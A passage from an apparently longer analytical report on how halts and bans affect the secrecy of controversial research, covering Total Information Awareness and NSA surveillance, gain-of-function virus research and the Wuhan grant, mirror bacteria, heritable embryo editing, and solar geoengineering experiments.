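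The council's judgement is a little too harsh. The ban removed the special reporting rules for TIA, but section 8131 still restricted where agencies could use the exempted tools. Some privacy research may also have continued. ARDA refused to say whether it was funding any, and Harris wrote only that the protections in the prototype "may have been discontinued or scaled back".

The lost technology was also unfinished and might not have worked well. The National Research Council pointed out that hiding names in separate databases does not guarantee privacy once someone combines the databases. For example, one database might show that an unnamed 43-year-old man in a small town rented a van, and another might show that an unnamed man of the same age in the same town bought fertiliser. Together with a list of the town's residents, these records may be enough to identify him.

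Even before the ban, DARPA had not done enough about privacy. The Department of Defense Inspector General criticised the agency for failing to assess the risks early, but did not find that TIA had violated anyone's privacy. Because the programme was open, auditors and critics could at least demand improvements.

### The NSA's own surveillance

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been eavesdropping on people in the United States without warrants. Two months later, Harris's article raised the possibility that the agency had used TIA's tools to do so, though his documents did not show this. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, told him that the NSA had not used the tools this way as part of TIA's research, but that he couldn't speak about what the agency might have done separately.

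The NSA's programme, Stellar Wind, had begun soon after the attacks of 2001, before the public had heard of TIA. It collected phone calls, emails and records of who had contacted whom. In *Giving In to the Surveillance State*, a 2012 *New York Times* article reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, Harris wrote that the NSA was pursuing its own version of TIA on a scale Poindexter had only imagined. The NSA's programme was already secret before the outcry over TIA, so the outcry cannot have caused its secrecy.

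In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. They included a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over records of every call on its network. They also described PRISM, a programme that collected emails and other material from nine internet companies. The leaks showed that the government was collecting the kinds of records people had feared it would collect in 2002, but no published document shows that Basketball or Topsail was used for this surveillance.

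Harris went further in his 2013 interview, saying that the TIA work had become part of the NSA's larger surveillance system. This is plausible, because ARDA developed technology mainly for the NSA, but his published evidence shows where the research moved rather than how the agency used it. He also said that the privacy advocates who had celebrated the ban did not know about this. That is wrong, since the ACLU and Sobel had both warned in 2003 about continuing work.

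He had made a more specific claim in 2012, that the NSA adopted many of Poindexter's ideas but left out two protections he had planned for the programme Congress abolished: hiding people's identities until a court allowed their release, and keeping logs to show whether the agency was collecting innocent Americans' communications.

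## Research on dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria, 2011–2026

Gain-of-function research, in the broadest sense, changes an organism's genes in a way that gives it a new or stronger ability. Most of it is uncontroversial, but some experiments are disputed because they make a virus or bacterium more infectious, more deadly or harder to treat. Virologists who do this work hope to learn which natural changes could lead to a pandemic, so that they can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

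Researchers suspended part of this work in 2012, and the US government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and again in 2025. Most of these virologists work in universities and publish their results, whereas the money for Total Information Awareness moved into a classified budget. But the government's pauses did not bind private or foreign laboratories, and many people believe the 2014 pause pushed dangerous experiments to Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared.

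### Bird flu in ferrets

By the end of 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted fewer than 600 human cases of H5N1 bird flu since 2003. Nearly 60% of these patients had died, although doctors had probably missed many mild cases. The virus rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily between people. Each produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do.

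The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the common use of "gain of function" in policy debates to these projects. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson writes in *Headwinds and harm* that journalists first reported the work and the public then picked it up. In January 2012 the *New York Times* published an editorial headlined "An Engineered Doomsday".

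By then the two papers had been submitted to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, had asked the authors and editors to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could not require this because the research was not classified. Officials hoped to share the full papers with scientists who needed them, but could not find a workable legal way to do so.

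The board changed its mind in March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing from the researchers. Fouchier explained that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died. The board approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

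On 20 January, a group of 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. Like the biologists before Asilomar, they stopped their own work and said so publicly, but this time newspapers had already reported the alarm. The moratorium lasted a year. In January 2013 they ended it for countries that had settled their safety rules, while scientists with American funding waited for the US government to finish its own. No breach seems to have come to light. Few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result.

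### The funding pause, 2014–2017

In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revealed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Food and Drug Administration staff also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these mistakes involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories did not have accidents.

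On 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly to mammals or more transmissible through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The government also asked researchers with other funding to stop such work voluntarily.

According to figures the NIH gave in 2017, the pause stopped 21 projects. The agency later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, which left 11 on hold. The MERS researchers had argued that they needed to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the NIH added an extra layer of review for such grants, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

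Scientists had spent much of the pause arguing about how likely a disaster was. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby started from past records, which suggested about a 0.2% chance per year that someone in a high-containment laboratory would catch a germ being studied there. They put the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would then spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives the yearly risk of a pandemic from one laboratory:

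- low estimate: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01%
- high estimate: 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

If such a pandemic killed 20 million people, even the low estimate would mean an average of 2,000 deaths for each year one laboratory did this research. Fouchier replied that general accident records did not describe his laboratory, which had extra barriers and vaccinated its staff. He calculated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. Anyone deciding whether to fund the work therefore has to choose between these assumptions, and outsiders can judge that choice only if they know the reasons for it.

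### The secret review panel

The panel that made these decisions after 2017 did not give its reasons. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set it up to examine proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic germ, and it reviewed only three projects in its first five years. In 2018 it approved flu experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories but did not announce the approvals. The public learned of them in February 2019 from a report in *Science*.

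HHS refused to name the panel's members or publish its reviews, saying that grant applications contain confidential information. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that the government was funding experiments it did not want people to know about. But this secrecy began after the halt had ended, and agencies routinely keep grant reviews confidential. The public could read the results when the researchers published them, but it could not see the decision to allow the work while objections might still have changed it.

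The panel also saw only what funding agencies sent it. In 2022 Boston University scientists tested altered forms of the COVID-19 virus in mice. Michael Kinch, in *Egg on Our Face*, says the experiments were apparently safe, but the scientists had not first sought permission or guidance from the NIH institute that funds infectious disease research. The university replied that its own safety committee and the city had approved the work, and that it had not needed federal approval because it had not used federal money for the experiments themselves. The dispute began because the scientists had posted their results online. They weren't hiding the work, but the federal rules had not alerted the government to it in advance.

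### Did the pause push research to Wuhan?

Since 2020 some critics have argued that American officials responded to the 2014 pause by moving forbidden research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They usually point to an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied animal viruses and passed part of the money to the institute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | EcoHealth's five-year NIH grant for research on bat coronaviruses begins |
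| October 2014 | The US government pauses funding for some gain-of-function research |
| May to July 2016 | The NIH asks whether the pause covers the Wuhan experiments and decides that it does not |
| December 2017 | The pause ends |
| July 2019 | The NIH renews the grant |
| April 2020 | The NIH terminates the grant |

The grant began more than four months before the pause, so the pause can't have caused it. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, and the Wuhan virologist Shi Zhengli had published together since 2005. Shi's institute also had Chinese government funding, and the American grant gave it only about $600,000 over five years. China had other programmes of this kind. In May 2013 a group in Harbin reported in *Science* that it had made hybrid bird flu viruses that spread between guinea pigs. The pause would have displaced research to China only if a project had stopped in the United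 States and restarted there, and no public inquiry seems to have found one.

Critics have better evidence for the narrower complaint that the NIH let risky work in Wuhan continue during the pause. In 2016 its staff noticed that EcoHealth planned to make hybrids of bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth argued that the pause did not apply, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses caused disease in people. The NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for public access to records, says the reviewers had concerns but relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks.

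In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one of the hybrids became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in its 2018 progress report. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general concluded that neither the NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. EcoHealth had sent one annual report almost two years late, and the Wuhan institute never handed over the laboratory notebooks the NIH asked for. Shi had told *Science* that her laboratory did some of its coronavirus research at biosafety level 2, which many American virologists thought was too low.

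Officials and critics still disagree about whether to call these experiments gain-of-function research. Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told Congress in 2024 that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the general sense of the term, but not the kind covered by the special rules. The NIH itself had decided which experiments those rules covered, which weakens this defence.

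Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from. The NIH says the viruses studied under its grant were too different genetically to have become the pandemic virus, but it can say this only of the viruses it knows about. In 2023 four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory accident. The Central Intelligence Agency also leaned towards a laboratory accident in January 2025, with low confidence. Almost all the agencies judged that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. A WHO advisory group said in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the data the group asked for.

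Many virologists think the virus jumped from animals to people at a Wuhan market, because early cases clustered around it and scientists found genetic traces of susceptible animals there. Supporters of the laboratory theory find it suspicious that the outbreak began in a city with a leading centre for bat coronavirus research. They also cite a 2018 proposal in which EcoHealth and its partners, including the Wuhan institute, asked DARPA for money to engineer these viruses. DARPA turned it down, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead.

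Even proof of a laboratory accident would not show that the US pause had caused it. The institute could have been using Chinese money to study a virus from a cave, as it would have done without the pause.

### The order of May 2025

President Donald Trump favours the laboratory theory. On 5 May 2025 he ordered agencies to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that he implied such work could have caused the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* says a new policy from the previous administration had been due to take effect the next day.

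Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, a change it announced in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It then paused 40 existing projects, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. About half concerned tuberculosis, which critics thought an odd target for a measure against pandemics because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

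The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took almost 15 months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for missing the deadline. The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for experiments that could seriously harm society and are likely to have any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's protection, or bringing back an extinct germ. The policy applies to any germ, whereas earlier rules concentrated on a limited list. If an experiment might fall into one of the seven categories, a single independent body must review it first.

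That body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which addresses the main complaint about the HHS panel. It can still leave out trade secrets and anything that might endanger national security.

The policy is much less strict about private research. Universities and companies that receive federal money for the life sciences must tell their funding agency about risky work they do with other money. The agency may treat these reports as confidential business information, so the public might not learn about the work. A company with no federal money does not have to report its work. The policy "strongly" encourages such companies to adopt similar precautions and says that officials will look into further laws.

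Federally funded scientists who find that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they don't, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. Penalizing only the failure to stop and report is sensible, but a report could still end a project that someone has spent years on. The policy also ties compliance to the federal law on false claims for government money. This gives colleagues a reason to speak up, because whistleblowers can sue under that law and keep part of what the government recovers.

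The new rules were not yet in operation in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that paused projects would stay paused until the agency had issued detailed guidance and the review body existed. The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* was still telling researchers to wait for the guidance. By then, some projects had been paused for well over a year.

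### Supporters, critics and displacement

Supporters think researchers have had too much freedom to decide which rules apply to them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) says that some used subjective readings of earlier policies to avoid oversight. EcoHealth's exchange with the NIH partly supports this charge. Wain-Hobson, who calls the 2026 policy excellent, doubts that the research has any benefits. He wants its defenders to name one test, drug or vaccine that came from making a germ more dangerous, rather than from ordinary gain-of-function work.

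His opponents answer that nobody can separate the two so neatly in advance. The American Society for Microbiology said in a statement, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Huxiu quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research on infectious disease. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy so vague that it might be too loose or too strict.

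Some virologists also fear that if American universities can't study how a virus might change, laboratories in other countries or private companies may do so with less supervision. The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* summarises an August 2026 *New York Times* essay in which the molecular biologist Alina Chan counted at least 53 laboratories with the highest level of containment in 22 countries, up from at least 13 in 1999. Chan also worries about private and foreign research, but she wants an independent regulator with wider powers rather than fewer restrictions.

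There is little evidence that restrictions drive research abroad, though the fear is reasonable. Foreign laboratories were multiplying in years when the United States was funding gain-of-function research, so their growth does not show that restrictions had this effect. The earlier pause lasted three years and covered at most a few dozen projects, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent ban would do.

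The policy will probably also leave American officials knowing less about research abroad. It bans federal funding for any life sciences research in "countries of concern", a list that officials had yet to publish but that will almost certainly include China. The NIH supervised the Wuhan grant badly, but without the grant it would not have had progress reports or the right to ask for more.

### Mirror bacteria

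Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a living cell built entirely from these reversed molecules.

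On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published an appeal in *Science* asking their colleagues not to try to create mirror organisms. Several of them had once hoped to do so but changed their minds after studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group published a 299-page technical report with the appeal and estimated that scientists were at least ten years away from being able to create such organisms.

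Their argument depends on the shape of molecules. Immune systems often recognise germs by molecules that fit together like a hand and a glove, so a mirror bacterium might cause a severe infection before the body responded properly. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it, and the microbes that eat bacteria might not digest it. It could then spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

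The mirror bacterium would also have disadvantages. It could not use many ordinary nutrients, and its reversed molecules might make attaching to human cells harder. British government science advisers have pointed out the uncertainty about attachment, according to the Russian-language kz24.news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Scientists can't test these arguments fully without building the organism, which the 38 want to prevent.

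Most specialists seem to accept the basic request. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said nearly everyone agrees that creating mirror life is "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Specialists find it harder to agree on where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make useful drugs much more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to creating a mirror cell.

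There is still no treaty on mirror life. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued a warning in 2026. In July of that year, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life. The firmest official step so far came the same month, when a footnote in the new American policy put mirror organisms under its funding ban. Specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss safeguards. Huxiu says that no government has passed a law against the research, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

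Scientists started this halt before much of the public had heard of mirror life. They could not yet make mirror bacteria, so the halt has been easy to obey, and their compliance so far is weak evidence of what will happen when a laboratory gets close to making them.

### Did the warning spread dangerous knowledge?

The scientists who feared mirror bacteria published a report of nearly 300 pages about them, whereas Leo Szilard had tried to keep the danger of fission secret. Someone who wanted a weapon could learn from the report why such an organism might be hard to stop. A government with a secret programme like Biopreparat, which began as modern genetics was creating new possibilities, might be interested.

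Scientists had already discussed mirror cells openly for years, however, and *Wired* magazine had suggested in 2010 that they might "kill us all". The report mainly added a careful argument that the danger was real. It could not show that anyone can make a mirror bacterium, whereas the ferret experiments had shown that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. An attacker would still need major scientific advances and a lot of money, and would have no obvious way to protect their own side.

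Silence would have been risky too, because laboratories were already working openly towards mirror cells for harmless reasons, and their scientists could hardly avoid a danger that nobody had told them about. A private warning to the leading groups might have reached most of these scientists, but not the funders and governments whose help a lasting ban would need, and students would have kept entering the field. So publishing was probably the right choice. Nobody seems to have found evidence that the warning has encouraged misuse, but less than two years have passed and the technology is still far off, so there would be little evidence yet even if it had.

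## Embryo editing and solar geoengineering, 2015–2026: private work after public opposition

Biologists warned against mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could make them. Scientists made a similar appeal about editing human embryos in 2015, only three years before He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He made the announcement in November 2018, having hidden the experiment from most of the people who could have stopped it.

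Heritable embryo editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting child can pass on to later generations. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Opposition has limited public research on both, while private companies have raised tens of millions of dollars to pursue them. Most of these companies have announced their plans but keep some things confidential, and it isn't obvious that they do so because of opposition.

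### The summit of 2015

Most embryo editing uses CRISPR, in which a guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it may lose or add a few DNA letters, which often disables the gene, or it may copy a template that the researchers supply. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place and that occasionally a whole chromosome goes missing.

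In April 2015 researchers in Guangzhou reported using CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The news led to headlines about designer babies, but most of the organised response came from scientists. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington, with Asilomar as an obvious model. David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, chaired it.

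The organising committee said it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Laboratory research could continue. The statement amounted to a moratorium on such pregnancies, but the committee could not enforce it and did not explain how anyone would recognise a consensus. The organisers of the most recent summit, in London in 2023, said that neither the safety research nor the public debate was complete.

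### Chinese and American rules

In 2003, long before CRISPR, China's health ministry banned fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but the rule set no criminal penalties.

Since 1996, the US Congress has refused to fund research that destroys human embryos. Since December 2015, its annual spending bills have also barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials with edited embryos, which in practice makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Privately funded laboratory work remains legal in most states. Stanford law professor Hank Greely explained in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that the FDA has jurisdiction only once someone puts the embryo into a woman.

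Both American rules probably make the research harder to see. The funding ban leaves much of it to private companies, which have less obligation to publish than scientists with federal grants. The other rule stops companies from applying to the FDA for a trial, so the regulator has no formal chance to examine their data.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team injected CRISPR into the eggs along with the sperm, targeting CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people naturally lack 32 letters of this gene, and those who inherit the deletion from both parents are highly resistant to infection.

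The medical case for the experiment was weak. Clinics could already wash sperm to keep a father with HIV from infecting his child, and some strains of the virus can enter cells without CCR5.

Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so adding or removing letters garbles everything after that point unless the number is a multiple of three. One twin, whom the team called Nana, had one letter added to one copy of CCR5 and four letters missing from the other, which should disable both. Her sister, Lulu, had 15 letters missing from one copy, which removes five of the protein's building blocks but leaves the rest readable. Her other copy was unchanged, so she can probably still catch HIV. Neither girl has the natural 32-letter deletion, and nobody had studied what their new versions of the gene would do.

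He Jiankui said that samples taken at birth confirmed the edits. Kiran Musunuru, a geneticist at the University of Pennsylvania who read the unpublished manuscript, saw signs of mosaicism, which means that different cells carry different edits. Mosaicism is hard to rule out before a pregnancy because a laboratory can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo. If a fraction *f* of the cells has a harmful edit and the laboratory tests *n* cells at random, the chance of missing it is

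(1 − f)ⁿ

If one cell in five is affected and five cells are tested, the chance of missing every affected cell is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The problem is worse in practice, because laboratories usually take the cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta rather than the child.

### Who knew

Several scientists knew about He Jiankui's experiment before he announced it, despite his reputation as a lone rogue. They included Michael Deem, his former supervisor at Rice University; Stephen Quake, in whose Stanford laboratory he had worked; and Craig Mello, a Nobel Prize winner who advised one of his companies and learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Some of the scientists he told objected or urged him to get proper ethical approval, but none made the plan public. A public relations consultant and reporters from the Associated Press also knew.

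He Jiankui put more effort into deceiving people closer to the work. A Chinese court found that he and two colleagues had forged an ethics approval. They also had other men take blood tests in place of the fathers, whose HIV barred them from this kind of fertility treatment under Chinese rules. The doctors did not know that the embryos they transferred had been edited. The team registered the trial only in November 2018, when the experiment was largely over, and a journalist soon found the entry.

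This was a covert breach of a ban, since the forged approval and substituted blood tests make sense only as ways around rules. But the main Chinese rule was 15 years old and was not a response to public outcry about CRISPR. The ban also had not driven existing work into secrecy, because nobody had been making edited babies openly.

Ambition explains much of the remaining secrecy. He Jiankui had prepared videos for the public and a paper for a leading journal, so he meant to hide the work only until he could announce a success. In 1971, Robert Pollack had objected to this way of working.

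Secrecy made the experiment more dangerous. An honest review would almost certainly have stopped the team from using Lulu's embryo, which carried the risks of editing with little prospect of the benefit.

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. By then a third edited child had been born to another couple. China changed its criminal law in 2021, and anyone who implants an edited human embryo now faces up to seven years in prison.

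### The companies of 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, several American start-ups wanted to edit embryos. In NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025), the entrepreneur Cathy Tie promised that her company, later called Manhattan Genomics, would work "in the light, with transparency". The company did not reveal how much money it had raised, who had invested or when it hoped to succeed.

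The company closed in March 2026. Tie blamed "co-founder conflict", according to Undark, but the press release for her next company, Origin Genomics, calls the closure a "constructive conclusion". Origin says that it will work only in the United States, under independent ethical oversight, and that it is "solely focused on research".

NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie later showed reporters around Origin's New York laboratory but asked them not to reveal its address for security reasons. The public loses little by not knowing the address. Scientists at the laboratory take stem cells from donated embryos and use them to test gene editors. One couple had both donated embryos and invested in the company. Tie, who was once briefly married to He Jiankui, says he has no role in the company.

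Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised almost $30 million. An article reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of embryo editing, called this the largest known investment in the field. The backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, told NPR in August 2025 that he was still evaluating whether to help build such a company. But in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that December, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Long said Preventive had incorporated six or seven months earlier. Founders often register a company before they are sure of their plans, so this isn't good evidence of deception. Still, Harrington didn't announce the company until autumn, when it already had the money.

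Long and her colleagues also found that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. They reported that executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term without enough research to show it was safe. He told KTVU that the company was doing only laboratory research.

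The interest in the Emirates is the clearest effect of the American ban. If Preventive went there openly, this would be displacement. Others have considered similar moves. The head of Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, talked publicly on a podcast about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. The company closed in late 2025, and the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces a report that attributes its closure and that of Manhattan Genomics to money problems and internal conflict.

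### Are the companies honest about their aims?

Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR he did not think the companies were being honest about their reasons. He believes they want to improve babies rather than prevent disease. Tie denies this, and Preventive says it is interested only in preventing disease.

Urnov is suspicious partly because few couples need editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene and the disease requires two, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being affected. With four embryos, the chance that at least one is unaffected is 1 − (1/4)⁴, or 99.6%, so doctors can test the embryos and choose a healthy one. If every embryo would inherit the disease, editing is the only way for a couple to have a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them. According to a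 2019 analysis cited by Undark, such couples probably account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States.

The market for preventing disease may be larger than that, because many couples produce only a few embryos and some of those do not survive. The couple who invested in Origin had one embryo without the mother's cancer mutation and lost the pregnancy. But a dozen births a year would not make much of a business, so investors may hope to sell more than disease prevention. Some people in the field openly discuss enhancement. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist Max Berry showed a slide describing heritable editing as "only for enhancement".

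### Calls for a longer moratorium

After the twins' birth, the geneticist Eric Lander and others, including Paul Berg, proposed an international moratorium. According to BioEdge (2025), it would have lasted five years, after which a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice and discussed the arguments with others. In May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The stem cell scientist Paul Knoepfler also argued for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), which he wrote after a new study of base editing, a more precise form of CRISPR, in human embryos.

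The legal scholar Kerry Lynn Macintosh objects that the technology could do much good and that waiting for a broad social consensus is the wrong response. Harrington's objection is closer to the claim about secrecy. He says that serious scientists and regulators have avoided the field, and that this has let "fringe groups" take dangerous shortcuts. He Jiankui's experiment gives this argument some support, but he was a well-connected university scientist, and experts who knew about the experiment failed to stop him. Harrington also has an obvious interest in the argument, since his own company is the respectable alternative he recommends.

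The newsletter *Human Possibilities* argues that a moratorium "cannot create the visibility" needed to enforce it (*Human Possibilities*). Inspectors can watch for the rare materials and large buildings that nuclear weapons require, but an edited pregnancy needs only a laboratory, a clinic and money. Countries could reduce the problem by requiring companies to register embryo-editing research. Laboratory work could then continue, and unexplained gaps would be easier to notice.

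Patent holders provide another check. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the newer editing methods, told Undark that its written licences forbid using the methods to make heritable changes in people. That might deter a company with investors to protect, but perhaps not a clinic in a country where the patents are hard to enforce.

### How to reflect sunlight

Averaged over the whole planet, each square metre at the top of the atmosphere receives about 340 watts of sunlight. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect about 30% of it, and the Earth absorbs the rest. Blocking 1% of the incoming light would therefore reduce the energy absorbed by

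340 × 0.70 × 0.01 ≈ 2.4 watts per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, so the reduction would offset more than half of that.

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo showed that reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, can cool the Earth. Its sulphur gases formed a haze of reflective droplets there, and the Earth cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Particles can stay in the stratosphere for a year or more because no rain washes them out. Aircraft could release similar particles but would have to keep replacing them.

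Cloud brightening works closer to the ground. Ships spray fine sea salt into low clouds, and water condenses on the extra particles, so the same amount of water forms more droplets, each of them smaller. Eight times as many droplets, each half as wide, have twice the total surface area, so they reflect more light. The effect is local and fades within days.

Neither method removes carbon dioxide, and critics also worry about changes in regional weather. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes the danger of "termination shock", in which a war or financial collapse stops the spraying after decades and much of the postponed warming arrives at once.

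### The end of SCoPEx

Harvard scientists wanted to study how particles behave in the stratosphere. Their experiment, SCoPEx, would have sent a balloon about 20 kilometres up to release at most a couple of kilograms of material such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and then fly back through the plume to measure it. The amount was far too small to affect the climate.

The team had published its plans, and Harvard had appointed an outside advisory committee. In 2021 the scientists arranged to test the balloon's equipment in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that the organisers had not talked to the Saami or the Swedish public first. Marcus adds in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that Saami opponents thought the plan violated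 their philosophy towards the Earth and did nothing about the causes of climate change.

The advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. Harvard ended SCoPEx in March 2024 without releasing any particles. Nobody seems to have continued the project in secret, and its scientists kept publishing about geoengineering.

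### Alameda, 2024

The next American team tried to attract less attention. On 2 April 2024, researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, now a museum, in Alameda, California. They wanted to see whether their machine produced particles of the right size, and did not intend to change any clouds.

The *New York Times*, which had advance access, reported that the organisers had kept the details quiet because they feared critics would try to stop them. City officials learned of the experiment from the newspaper. In May the city told the researchers to stop while it investigated. Its consultants found no significant health risk from the salt spray, but in June the city council voted unanimously against letting the experiment resume.

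Alameda reverses the usual claim that halts drive research into hiding. Its organisers concealed the work because they expected opposition, not because of a halt, and the concealment became a large part of what people opposed. The consultants' findings had removed the most obvious other reason for saying no. According to Marcus, residents were outraged that nobody had consulted them.

More openness might not have saved the experiment, since SCoPEx was much more open and still failed. Some people object to any research on geoengineering, and they would have come to a well-advertised meeting too. But publishing a plan on a university website is a poor substitute for asking a town's permission, and the people who stopped the work were nearby residents whom neither team had talked to before choosing a site.

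Politico later obtained documents showing that the team had also been planning a test over an area of ocean larger than Puerto Rico. Some residents had suspected that the small test was the start of something bigger, and they were right, though the plan was at an early stage and the researchers had described some of their longer-term aims in public.

### Mexico and the American states

A lack of notice also contributed to Mexico's ban. In 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of the small American company Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide over Baja California without asking the Mexican government. After he told a journalist about the launches, the environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent among its reasons.

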